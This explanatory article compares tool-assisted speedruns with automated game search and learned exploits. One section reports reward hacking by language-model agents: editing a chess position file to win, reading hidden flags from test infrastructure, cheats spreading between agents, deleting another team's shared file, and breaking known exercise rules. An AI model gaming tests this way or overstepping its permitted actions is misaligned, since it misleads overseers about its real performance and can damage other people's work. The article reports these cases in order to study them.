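The problem was that the system saved states from which Simon could not survive. If a stomper is already coming down, there may be no input that gets him out in time, but he is still at full health, so the system treated the state as a good starting point. It also kept the earliest arrival in each bucket, because that one had the most time left. Once it had saved an unsurvivable state for a square under a stomper, every attempt from there ended in the same death.

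The engineers shrank the squares to 16 pixels. The old squares were left over from *Mario*, and none of them fitted entirely into the safe gaps between stompers. With the smaller ones, the system could save a state in a gap and pass the stompers one at a time. The engineers also added the positions of the three stompers to the values that define a bucket, so that the system distinguished standing under a rising stomper from standing under a falling one. The system then defeated Dracula.

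With a still finer grid, almost any input would have led to a new square, and the system would have wasted time on states that hardly differ.

Murphy had encountered doomed states in 2013, when Mario ran at Goombas, and handled them by playing each candidate move forward several hundred frames. This takes a great deal of computing but doesn't require anyone to understand the game's enemies. Antithesis solved the problem with less computing, after a person had looked at the map, understood stompers and found three more memory addresses. The article doesn't mention any glitches or how much computing the whole game took.

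### The red door

In *Metroid* (1986), Samus explores a large maze and finds equipment that opens up new areas. Antithesis first based its search on her position on the map. The system visited everywhere it could reach without passing a red door, which takes five missiles to open, but could not get the bombs behind it. It had found the missiles, but a search that presses random buttons fires them almost at once, and shooting enemies was also a quick way to make progress. As a result, hardly any saved state away from the missile pickup still had five.

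The article rejects two remedies. Adding the number of missiles to the buckets would ensure that Samus eventually stood at the door with five, but it would require a separate set of buckets for every number, and adding health or anything else that turned out to matter would multiply the buckets further. Accepting only states with five or more missiles would rule out places that Samus can reach only by firing some. The engineers instead wanted the buckets to depend on position alone, and the system to keep the state with more missiles when two fall into the same bucket.

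This is slow to carry out. When the system finds a better way to reach an early point, all the saved states beyond it still descend from the worse version, and the improvement has to spread through them bucket by bucket. With a naive method, the work grows with the square of the number of states. The engineers therefore had the system keep a graph of which buckets lead to which and how long each transition takes, and focus on the most important bottlenecks. The graph has to change whenever the search finds a shortcut, such as a way through a wall.

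The engineers tried health first, and the search became much faster, since a healthier Samus survives longer. When they added missiles, the search got the bombs immediately. They also had it reduce the health of bosses, and it eventually finished the game. Along the way it collected health and missiles by standing and shooting weak enemies where they kept appearing, a tactic the engineers had not programmed.

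The search constantly found glitches. Samus went through walls and into rooms that do not exist, and used bomb jumps to enter one boss's lair out of order. The system had got past the red door by glitches before the missile problem was solved, but the article still treats the door as an obstacle. A TASer would have used the glitch. In another run, random presses on the password screen produced a password that starts the game with powerful equipment. The engineers discarded that run as cheating. The search had no rule against it, so a person had to do the sixth job and judge the result.

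Finishing a game by search is still some way from producing a good TAS. In the Hacker News discussion of *Optimizing our way through Metroid*, a reader pointed out that Samus bomb-jumps around a corridor when running straight through would probably be faster. The commenter wwilson, writing for the company, replied that the run gets cleaner the longer the system works on it, but that *Metroid* is very compute-intensive and the work was already near the limits of what BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could do for them. The article gives no figure for the computing involved.

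### More help and less

Antithesis gave its search the most help in *The Legend of Zelda* (1986), a game with 128 outdoor screens and over 230 dungeon rooms. The engineers defined 25 sub-goals, such as getting a particular item out of a particular dungeon. Because the game was still too big to search, they also chose the order of the dungeons from at least 5,040 possible orders. An objective based on enemies' total health failed at first because some enemies' health jumps to 128 when they die, so killing them made the total look worse. The engineers solved this by adding up the damage done instead. The search found several glitches that speedrunners use, although the engineers had not set out to find any.

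Antithesis gave its system the least help in *Gradius*, the shooter whose tool-assisted run desynced at the 2014 marathon. Staying alive is enough to win, because the screen scrolls by itself and each boss leaves if the player survives long enough. Antithesis first described weapons, upgrades and positions to the system, then cut the description down to the time since power-on and three bytes. These bytes showed whether a one-player game was running, whether it was paused, and whether the ship's death animation had played. The last byte was needed because the number of lives falls only after the animation ends, so a dying ship would otherwise have looked like the most advanced state so far. The system still beat the game, flying through walls and sheltering from one boss in a corner that bullets could not reach.

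The program also paused the game repeatedly. The engineers had barred it from continuing from a paused state, but it could still press pause. In *Tetris*, they stopped allowing the pause button once the game had started.

### Level 160

Antithesis' *tetris quest* shows how much can depend on one value. *Tetris* has no ending, so the engineer in charge set the goal of passing level 255, after which the level counter returns to 0. In late 2024 a 16-year-old, Michael Artiaga, had become the first person to do this by hand, on a cartridge modified to avoid crashes. The system used an objective written specially for the game:

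$$\begin{aligned} J = {} & -(\text{level} + 50)\times\text{holes}^2 + 10\times\text{depth} + 30\times\text{lines} \\ & + 50\times\text{readiness} + \text{game score}. \end{aligned}$$

Holes are empty squares that the player can no longer fill. Depth adds up how far down each piece landed, lines counts the completed rows, and readiness rewards a stack prepared for clearing four rows at once. The system tried random moves from saved states. For each combination of number of pieces played and column where the last piece went, it kept the state with the highest $J$.

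It got to level 160 and stopped. The engineer supposed that the game's code was breaking down so far beyond its intended limits, and left the problem for months. In fact the fault was in the harness. The game stores the number of lines in two bytes, and the engineer had misread how the higher one works. The error made no difference up to 1,599 lines. At 1,600, the program read 1,000. The term for lines therefore fell by

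$$30 \times (1{,}599 - 1{,}000) = 17{,}970,$$

and the system discarded every state that got past the barrier. After a trivial correction it went all the way to 255 and back to 0.

Murphy's coin ledge was the same sort of error. In both cases the search worked correctly on a faulty objective. Neither program could report the fault, and the person first suspected the search in one case and the game in the other.

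The *Tetris* runs also turned up glitches that the engineer could not find described anywhere, including one where the game freezes and the score changes from 999999 to FBFBFB. The search was not instructed to look for glitches, but the engineer points out that they would be easy to find in the saved data by searching for every moment when the number of lines rose by something other than 0 to 4. Potato Stomper proposed the same approach for the flagpole.

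One successful run received far more of the long straight pieces, the most useful kind, and fewer of the awkward S and Z shapes. The system kept whatever worked, so it probably ended up exploiting the random-number formula, much as a TASer manipulates luck, though nobody had told it that this was possible. Antithesis has published the input files, so other people can at least check these runs in an emulator.

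### The race on level 1-1

The company also lets conference visitors race its system to the end of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In the discussion of *Optimizing our way through Metroid*, wwilson recalled that at the last Strange Loop, a software conference, the fuzzer was winning comfortably until three professional speedrunners walked by and beat it. wwilson didn't give times or describe the hardware. The *Nyx-Net* result suggests that with enough processor cores a fuzzer could find a way through the level before anyone could finish it, so the outcome may depend as much on the hardware as on the method.

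Another reader asked whether simple fuzzing was now outperforming reinforcement learning agents. The company replied that the comparison is not quite fair, because a learning agent has to find a policy that wins honestly, whereas a fuzzer can take back moves. It added that anyone whose problem allows this would be crazy not to use it. TASers would agree, since savestates let them take back moves too, which the three speedrunners could not do.

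## Exploits found by reinforcement learning agents

A learning agent can't take back moves as a fuzzer can, but it can still win in ways nobody intended. The best-documented examples date from 2016 to 2019, when researchers trained small neural networks from scratch on one game at a time. Those agents were weak by today's standards, but the researchers published the rewards they used and what the agents did to earn them.

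### A boat that never finishes

*CoastRunners* is a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was the game's score. OpenAI had included the game in a benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

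The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

Circling the lagoon was not a glitch, since the game worked as its designers had built it. It was more like entering the wrong speedrun category, because a TASer going for the highest score might well do the same, but one going for the fastest finish would not.

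Google DeepMind (2020) tells the story a little differently. In its version, the points for hitting targets were a shaping reward, a small payment along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. OpenAI ran the experiment and describes the points as the game's own, so its version is probably right. DeepMind's general remark is useful all the same: shaping rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays only the change in value from one state to the next. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a trip that ends where it began then pays

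$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\bigr)=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)=0.$$

If $\Phi$ were the distance covered along the course, a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

OpenAI suggested other remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it learns a common-sense idea of what a race is for. Imitation would have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but it would also keep an agent from finding tricks that people don't already use, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to find them.

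### The blinking platforms

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their color by landing on them, and completes a level when all of them have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. The method learns a policy by trial and error, but it isn't reinforcement learning in the narrow sense because it uses only the final score and ignores the individual rewards within a game.

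The network looks at the last four screens and chooses an input. About 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$, determine its choices. The program makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the numbers in each, and has every copy play one game. It then takes the 50 copies with the highest scores and moves $\theta$ toward them, giving the best copies the largest weights $w$:

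$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. This is close to marzojr's genetic algorithm, except that marzojr would have altered a list of inputs, and this program alters the network that chooses them.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three times on each game, using 400 processors for 10 hours each time. They also trained their own version of a more elaborate evolution strategy from OpenAI for the same length of time. For *Q\*bert*, these were the average scores over 30 test games:

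| Training run | Simple evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The simple method found two exploits. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies, and the points for killing it earn an extra life, which replaces the one the agent lost. The agent then repeats the cycle. Like the boat that circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing its race, the agent is probably playing within the rules.

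The other is a bug. The agent completes the first level and then hops from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game does not advance to the second level, but the platforms blink and the score quickly rises to nearly a million before the time limit ends the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that this happens "for a reason unknown to us".

The trick failed in 22 of the 30 test games, where the same network got a low score. This fits the figures in the table, which imply that the other eight games averaged about 960,000 if those 22 scored around 10,000 each. The experimenters varied only the starting conditions of the test games, by having the agent do nothing for up to the first 30 steps. The network always picks the input it rates highest and the game itself adds no randomness, so each of the eight high-scoring games is in effect a small TAS that should play back exactly from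 its list of inputs.

*Q\*bert* shows that a machine does not always need a human hypothesis to find a trick. Bobo the King's script assumes one, and in nearly every search described so far, somebody already suspected what the trick was. In *Q\*bert* nobody did. People supplied the screen, the joystick, the score and the computing time, and the program found a bug that puzzled them. This is a very clear example of the lucky find that marzojr hoped for.

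This bug was relatively easy for the agent to find, though. The agent could already finish the first level, and the bug occurs right after it. Ordinary joystick movements trigger it, and the timing can't have been very delicate, because the network chose a new input only on every fourth frame. Most importantly, the bug greatly increases the score, which the program was maximizing. If the platforms had blinked without the score rising, the evolutionary search would have dropped the behavior at once, just as a frame-counting search would have dropped the firebar crash in *Super Mario Bros. 2*.

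Even this convenient bug turned up in only one of three training runs. Each run had up to a few thousand updates, with 798 games per update, so it may have played a million games or more. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report a bug in only one of the eight games, *Q\*bert*, so the method did not find bugs reliably.

### A demonstration made with tools

Random play earns points quickly in *Q\*bert* but almost never in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To get the first key, the character has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random inputs score about once in half a million steps.

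Salimans and Chen got around this with one recorded playthrough. They were novices at the game, so they built a tool that let them reverse time and correct their mistakes, which made the demonstration a tool-assisted run. It scored only 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, less than a tenth of what expert players report without tools.

Training began near the end of the recording, just before a reward, so the agent had to learn only the last few moves. Once at least 20 percent of its attempts did as well as the demonstration from that point, the program moved the start a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning of the game. Salimans and Chen explain the benefit with a toy problem, an $N$-step walk along a cliff where one of two inputs is right at each step and the other is fatal. Random play needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the end, while learning backward from a demonstration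 needs on the order of $N^2$. For $N = 30$, these are about a billion steps and about 900.

Training on the full game still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play at 60 frames a second. The agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It mostly followed the demonstration but picked up more diamonds. A little over four minutes in, it also used a key that reappears after enough time. Salimans and Chen had not known that the key reappears, and using it let the agent take a different route from theirs.

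The agent found the key without a hint, whether it is a glitch or an obscure rule. But as is usual in TASing, a person worked out the route and a program improved the execution. Go-Explore later scored far higher without a demonstration.

When Salimans and Chen had the game repeat the previous input a quarter of the time, the policy's average score fell to 10,000. The agent held up better than the Brute did on *Asterix* in the same kind of test, but the drop suggests it had learned this particular playthrough more than the game. The method also worked much worse on some other Atari games they tried.

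### Surfing on a box

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built their own game for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which makes their account unusually complete. Two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders have the first 40 percent of each 240-step game to prepare, and neither team scores during that time. On each later step, the hiders gain 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 if a seeker can, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no points directly for using objects.

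Over hundreds of millions of games, each team kept finding an answer to the other's latest strategy:

1. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
2. After another 75 million, the seekers pushed ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
3. Ten million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the seekers could move.

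Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers had learned to move a box to the locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter, although small teams often ran out of time.

Box surfing relies on a shortcut in the simulation, which lets an agent move by applying a force to itself whether or not it is standing on the ground. If the agent is on top of a box and holding on to it, the box moves too. A person who had this idea could have tested it in a minute, but the agents didn't start with the idea and needed around 90 billion steps of play to find it.

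Baker and colleagues list several unwanted behaviors in their hide-and-seek agents, including hiders running away from the play area behind boxes and agents exploiting small errors in the physics. They also list box surfing, but it is one of the six stages of strategy that they present as their main result.

The rooms, boxes and starting positions change from game to game, so no memorized sequence would have worked, which makes the surfing more impressive. When Baker and colleagues reduced the randomness, fewer of the six stages appeared.

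### Cheating by current agents

Most recent work on reward hacking concerns language-model agents, which write code, run commands and carry out long tasks. They don't begin with random inputs, and they exploit files more often than glitches.

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs and won no game by ordinary play. In one example, it edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. An older model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. Code execution glitches also end a game by changing its memory, but a TASer normally has to do this through the controller, whereas o3 did not limit itself to making chess moves.

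AI agents also cheat on cybersecurity tests. These tests usually ask an agent to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden string of text called the flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the successful attempts involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the flag from files belonging to the test itself. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and the models that kept cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's own infrastructure.

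According to Kouremetis, an earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs from a test of this kind. The gap is too large to be due to chance. NIST was reviewing old logs collected for other purposes, so differences in models, tasks and detection methods could all have contributed. In 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in agents' transcripts. It presents its results as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

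The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents running 20 different models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the high end, cheated in 62.8 percent, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

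These rates range from almost never to most of the time, both within and between companies, so capable agents evidently need not cheat often. The percentages depend heavily on the scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Its definition of cheating is also broad, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it has little in common with a boat-racing agent circling a lagoon to collect points.

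Cheats can also spread among agents, much as glitches spread among speedrunners. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, with no teammates' work to look at, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

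Reinforcement learning does not always produce cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, made to study how reward hacking emerges during training. The researchers found reward hacking harder to induce than they had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry cheating from one problem to another. An agent that plays *Q\*bert* a million times doesn't have to do this, because it needs only one bug in one game.

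### The same tracks, with and without a teacher

*Trackmania Nations Forever* is a racing game in which players drive short tracks against the clock. People make tool-assisted runs of it with TMInterface, a program that plays back exact lists of inputs and can search for better ones by varying them. Linesight, an open-source project that trains an agent by reinforcement learning, also uses TMInterface, so TASers and a learning agent have had the same tracks and much the same access to the game.

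Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* lists machine learning attempts in the game going back to 2017, when a German developer, Andreas Rottach, trained a network on screenshots of good driving, each labeled with the key the driver was pressing. A network like this can at best drive as well as its examples. Linesight's agent instead learns from its own attempts, and it beat ten of twelve world records in the game's official campaign. The project labels all its runs as tool-assisted and asks people not to submit them to the official leaderboards.

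Linesight's front page reports the records but not the techniques behind them. TrackMania RL, another person's extension of the project, gives more detail about the reward. In its basic form, the agent earns a fixed amount $r$ for each meter it advances along the center line of the track and pays a fixed amount $c$ for each millisecond. If the line is $L$ meters long and the car finishes in time $T$, the total is

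$$R = rL - cT.$$

The length $L$ is the same for everyone, so among finished races the fastest gets the highest reward. Distance along a line is also a potential in DeepMind's sense, so driving in circles would gain no reward and waste time, which avoids the *CoastRunners* problem. However, a person has to draw the line. A shortcut that leaves it would presumably give no reward until the car came back, so the agent is given a rough route in advance.

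The software also has optional bonuses for particular tricks. Two of them reward slides that good drivers use: the speedslide, in which the car slips sideways just enough to gain speed, and the neoslide, another kind of sideways slip. Here a person's knowledge of the tricks goes straight into the objective. TrackMania RL's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* compares training with and without them on a single track:

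| Training | Slide bonuses | Best time after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 24.53 s |
| From scratch | Small (0.01 each) | 24.94 s |
| Resumed from an agent with a time of 24.52 s | Small (0.01 each) | 24.52 s |
| Resumed from the same agent | Large (0.1 each) | Never finished |

(The resumed runs lasted a little under four hours.) The small bonuses made a new agent about 0.4 seconds slower and increased the training it needed to first finish the track from eight minutes to 19. With the large bonuses, an agent that could already drive well stopped finishing and used up the full 300 seconds every time. The documentation doesn't describe what the car was doing, but it may have been sliding back and forth to collect bonuses, as in the lagoon example.

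These are single runs by one person, so part of the difference could be luck. There is also some contrary evidence in TrackMania RL's *Experiment*, where a much longer run with slide bonuses midway through training got down to 24.15 seconds, although it differed in several other settings. The configuration described there as "Linesight-style" sets the slide bonuses to zero. Linesight's record runs probably used the same settings, though the documentation doesn't confirm this. If so, the agent found any slides in those runs through its own search for speed, without a bonus for sliding.

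Either way, a slide is a favorable case for a learning agent, because a slightly better angle soon makes the car slightly faster, and the agent is rewarded for the time it gains. Trackmania provides much less evidence about whether agents can find tricks that look like mistakes at first.

### Learned exploits beside tool-assisted ones

The table puts four learned exploits next to three tricks from tool-assisted runs.

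| Trick | When it pays | Wanted? | Form of the result | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagoon (*CoastRunners*) | Within seconds | No | Policy | Yes |
| Blinking platforms (*Q\*bert*) | Soon after the first level | A welcome surprise | Policy that works in 8 of 30 games | No |
| Reappearing key (*Montezuma's Revenge*) | After some minutes of ordinary play | Yes | Policy, easily upset | Yes |
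| Box surfing (hide-and-seek) | Within one 240-step game | Partly | Policy that works in varied rooms | Yes |
| Wall jump (*Super Mario Bros.*) | Within two seconds | Yes | Input list | Yes |
| Bully battery (*Super Mario 64*) | After up to 21 hours of charging | Yes | Input list or live play | Yes |
| Warp to the ending (*Super Mario Bros. 2*) | Only once four bytes are right | Yes | Input list | Yes |

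The two groups differ most in the delay before a trick brings a benefit. None of the learned exploits requires the agent to give up reward for long, partly because many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards. A reward $t$ frames away counts for only $\gamma^t$ times its value, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If $\gamma = 0.999$ and the game runs at 30 frames a second, a reward one minute away keeps about 17 percent of its value. After 21 hours of bumping into a bully, the fraction left is about $10^{-985}$. Evolution strategies don't need a discount, but they use only the total score from each game, so a network that charged the bully for 20 hours and then wandered off would score the same as one that stood still.

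Salimans and Chen's backward training could probably handle the bully. An agent could start beside a fully charged one, learn the collision, and then start a little earlier each time. But somebody would first need to have used the tool that reverses time to charge a bully, and to have had a reason for doing something so odd. The recording would therefore already give the agent the hypothesis.

Whether people want an exploit depends less on the exploit than on when they decide. Speedrunners decide beforehand by choosing a category, while researchers tend to find out what they wanted after seeing the result. OpenAI treated the boat agent's exploit as a failure, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the *Q\*bert* bug among their paper's contributions, although both agents had only raised their scores. The boat and box-surfing agents were given no rules against exploits. In the cybersecurity tests,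 people wrote the rules down first, and many models still broke them.

A TASer can rely on a trick that works on only one frame because an input list has to work only once. A policy has to work repeatedly in varying conditions, so training under random disturbances favors exploits like box surfing, which still work when performed somewhat imprecisely. Live speedrunners resemble learning agents more than they resemble TASers in this respect. Krithalith, for example, searched for a playable carpetless that would still work despite human error.

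The distinction between a policy and a list of inputs is not strict, because a policy's best attempt can be saved as a list. The *Trackmania* agent trained from scratch without bonuses finished about 63 percent of its test races after four hours, but only the best attempt matters for a record.

Researchers can sometimes explain an agent's exploit, and TASers sometimes use one before anyone can explain it. Baker and colleagues could explain box surfing because they had written the rules of the world it happened in, while TASers used the clock punch in *Super Mario 64* before it was understood. But TASers had a reason to look for an explanation, since it can show when to stop looking for something better, as Kehne's did. It can also help them use a trick in new places, as happened with the squish cancel. The *Q\*bert* network can only repeat its exploit, and not reliably. A TASer who studied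 one of its eight good games with a display of the game's memory might get further.

Language-model agents leave more evidence to study because they write as they work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in transcripts examined by UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about actions that the rules of a security exercise prohibited, and then took them. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules, but made exceptions for itself that it treated as acceptable. Such transcripts make it fairly easy to see how a cheat worked, but are less help in explaining why a model broke a rule it knew.

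## Language-model agents as speedrunners

A language-model agent can read a game's code, write search scripts and use what players have published about the game. It might therefore do more of a TASer's jobs than an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random. Before anyone measured this, researchers had looked at other ways to automate two of those jobs, planning the route and finding tricks.

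### Planning the route

Groß and colleagues describe a game as a graph

$$G = (V, E, w).$$

Each point in $V$ is an event, such as picking up an item or beating a boss. Each arrow in $E$ is a way of getting from one event to another, and $w$ is the time that takes. The best route is the quickest path that starts at the opening event, passes through every event the category requires, and finishes at the ending.

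This is harder because travel times change during the game. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, the working example, many categories do not require bombchus, bombs that run along the ground. Many speedruns still start by fetching some, because glitches that use explosives shorten later trips. If the detour takes 60 seconds and the bombchus save 4 seconds on each of 20 later trips, the runner ends up 20 seconds ahead. A planner that uses only the travel times at the start of the game would count the 60 seconds lost but not the 80 seconds saved.

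One remedy is to let each point represent a whole situation, including the player's location and items, so that every arrow has a fixed time again. With 30 items that the player may or may not have, each location already needs $2^{30}$ points, or about a billion. Some events can also happen repeatedly, because grass that drops bombs grows back, and Groß and colleagues expect this to make the graph infinite. A console's limited memory keeps the graph finite, but it would still be impractically large.

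They review some attempts by others to build a planner but did not build one themselves. Lafond studied the first three *Mega Man* games, in which clearing a stage gives the player a new power that speeds up other stages. Even under favorable assumptions, finding the best order is W[2]-hard, which means roughly that nobody expects a method that stays fast as such games grow. But the real games are small. Eight stages have only $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, and a computer can check them all quickly once somebody has measured how much time each power saves in each stage.

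Two players used evolutionary algorithms to plan routes. Iškovs planned a run of the role-playing game *Morrowind* in which the player becomes the leader of every possible faction. He drew a graph of which quests depend on which, evolved routes through it with a program, and then made many adjustments by hand. When Groß and colleagues wrote, the leaderboard for this category had one entry, by a runner who had learned Iškovs's route. JaV, a *Trackmania* player, treated a track's checkpoints as the cities in a travelling salesperson problem, removed implausible connections, ran a genetic algorithm and test-drove the results. Groß and colleagues call this one of the rare cases in which such a program improved the times on a leaderboard.

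In both cases a person drew the graph and the program chose a path through it. A new glitch often adds an arrow to the graph, such as a way through a wall, and this kind of planner cannot propose new arrows. Groß and colleagues therefore think that routes without glitches are easier to define formally.

### A spike jump on the PICO-8

In *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) worked on the other job, finding a trick. They used the PICO-8, a "fantasy console", which is a game engine with deliberately tight limits like those of an old machine. One of its best-known games is the 2015 platformer *Celeste Classic*. Spikes in *Celeste* kill the player only if she is moving toward them, so she can rise through a row of spikes from below and touch the floor they stand on. That restores her air dash, a short burst of movement in mid-air, so she can jump off and dash across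 the remaining spikes. Players call this a spike jump. The researchers wanted an agent that could do one in *Celeste Tech Training*, a game that teaches speedrunning techniques.

They built three prototypes, none of which uses a language model.

| Prototype | How it searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the game itself | It doesn't | Performs a spike jump that the researchers wrote in by hand |
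| Script using Celia, a tool for making PICO-8 tool-assisted runs | Plays random input lists and scores each one | Rediscovers the spike jump after a short series of runs |
| Python program using Celia | Steps forward and back one frame at a time, favoring new states | Generates and plays input lists in three other games |

The version inside the game failed because it couldn't make savestates. A PICO-8 program can copy the game's memory elsewhere, but it can't access the record of what the running program was doing, so it can't restore the game to an earlier state. Celia got around this by controlling the game from outside.

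The script that found the spike jump had an easier search because it started each attempt from the right spot and changed its inputs only on every fifth frame. The PICO-8 has six buttons, so one second of play at 30 frames a second allows $2^{180}$, or about $10^{54}$, input lists. Choosing inputs only on every fifth frame cuts this to $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion. That is still far more than the script can have tried, so a fair number of different lists must lead to a spike jump. Basic Bot's random pressing also works over stretches this short.

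The Python program is the most general of the three, because it needs no changes to the game. But Cook and colleagues report only that it ran on the three games, not that it found any tricks in them, and they did not try it on the spike jump.

They note that rediscovering a glitch is not the same as searching for a new one. A program that can already do the spike jump will keep doing it, and forbidding the jump is awkward because it works with many different timings and with useless button presses mixed in. They suggest rewarding only attempts that beat the known trick's time, or giving the program situations that nobody knows how to beat. Some evidence supports the second approach. *Super Mario Bros.* level 2-1 accidentally became such a situation when its spring stopped working, and a fuzzer got through it with a wall jump.

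Cook and colleagues also point out that researchers often rule out tricks in advance by limiting what an agent can press. They know of no game-playing agent that has ever had access to a game's settings, yet players in speedruns of *Resident Evil 7* open the graphics menu several times to change the frame rate limit.

### Made by hand or by search

Cook and colleagues write that TAS runs are made manually and "are not guided by AI search". Many players would agree. In *AI*, an undated blog post prompted by Linesight's faster route on an old *Trackmania* track, Marshall argues that a TAS can be only as creative as the person making it.

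People choose the route and nearly always have the ideas, but TASers also use programs to find inputs. One program found the fastest known solutions to most of *Kwirk*. Another found the best known movements for the Mother Brain fight, and Scattershot optimizes stretches of *Super Mario 64*. In a milder form of automation, a run on TASVideos uses code that sets which position the character walks toward in each region. The run's maker does not consider this a bot, because it does no real thinking.

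The only prototype that found the spike jump pressed random buttons and scored the results, as Basic Bot does. If that counts as AI for speedrunning, TASers have been using AI for years. One could defend the statement by saying that brute force is not AI, but then the prototype would not count as AI either.

### Ten games, played live or edited

Fujinuma and colleagues, most of them at the AI evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of Washington, built SpeedrunBench because many language models can now finish games, so completion alone no longer separates them. The benchmark has ten games. *Super Mario Bros.*, *Pokémon Blue* and *Mario Kart 64* are each paired with an open-source game of the same kind, respectively *SuperTux*, *Tuxemon* and *TuxCart*. The other four are *Super Mario Land*, *Civilization*, the shooter *Wolfenstein 3D* and a maze puzzle called *Astray*. The published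 figures cover five of the ten games.

In live play, the agent looks at the screen and chooses the next input or a short series of them. In the editing settings, it works more like a TASer, submitting a complete list of inputs without seeing any pictures of the game. The benchmark replays the list and reports the frame on which the run reached the goal, or that it failed. The agent normally has 200 turns, and its fastest working list counts. Some agents start with somebody else's finished run, which Fujinuma and colleagues call a seed, and others start from scratch.

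### The first badge

In *Pokémon Blue*, a player trains creatures to fight and collects badges by beating gym leaders. The task was to win the first badge. These are the live results:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Compared with the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 times |

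Claude Opus 5 took about 44 minutes and the human about 11. Part of the difference came from two blackouts, in which all of the player's creatures faint and the game sends him back to heal. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got stuck earlier and never won the badge.

The comparison may favor the agents. The human figure apparently comes from the opening of a glitchless record run of the whole game, which took 1 hour 43 minutes. Someone racing only to the first badge could perhaps go faster, because a full run may spend time early on things that save time later.

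Nine agents then tried to improve Claude Opus 5's run by editing it. Kimi K3 did best, cutting 24.4 percent of the frames. That would leave about 121,000, still three times the record. Most of its gain came around turn 90, when it found a way to avoid the blackout at the gym.

### Better without a head start

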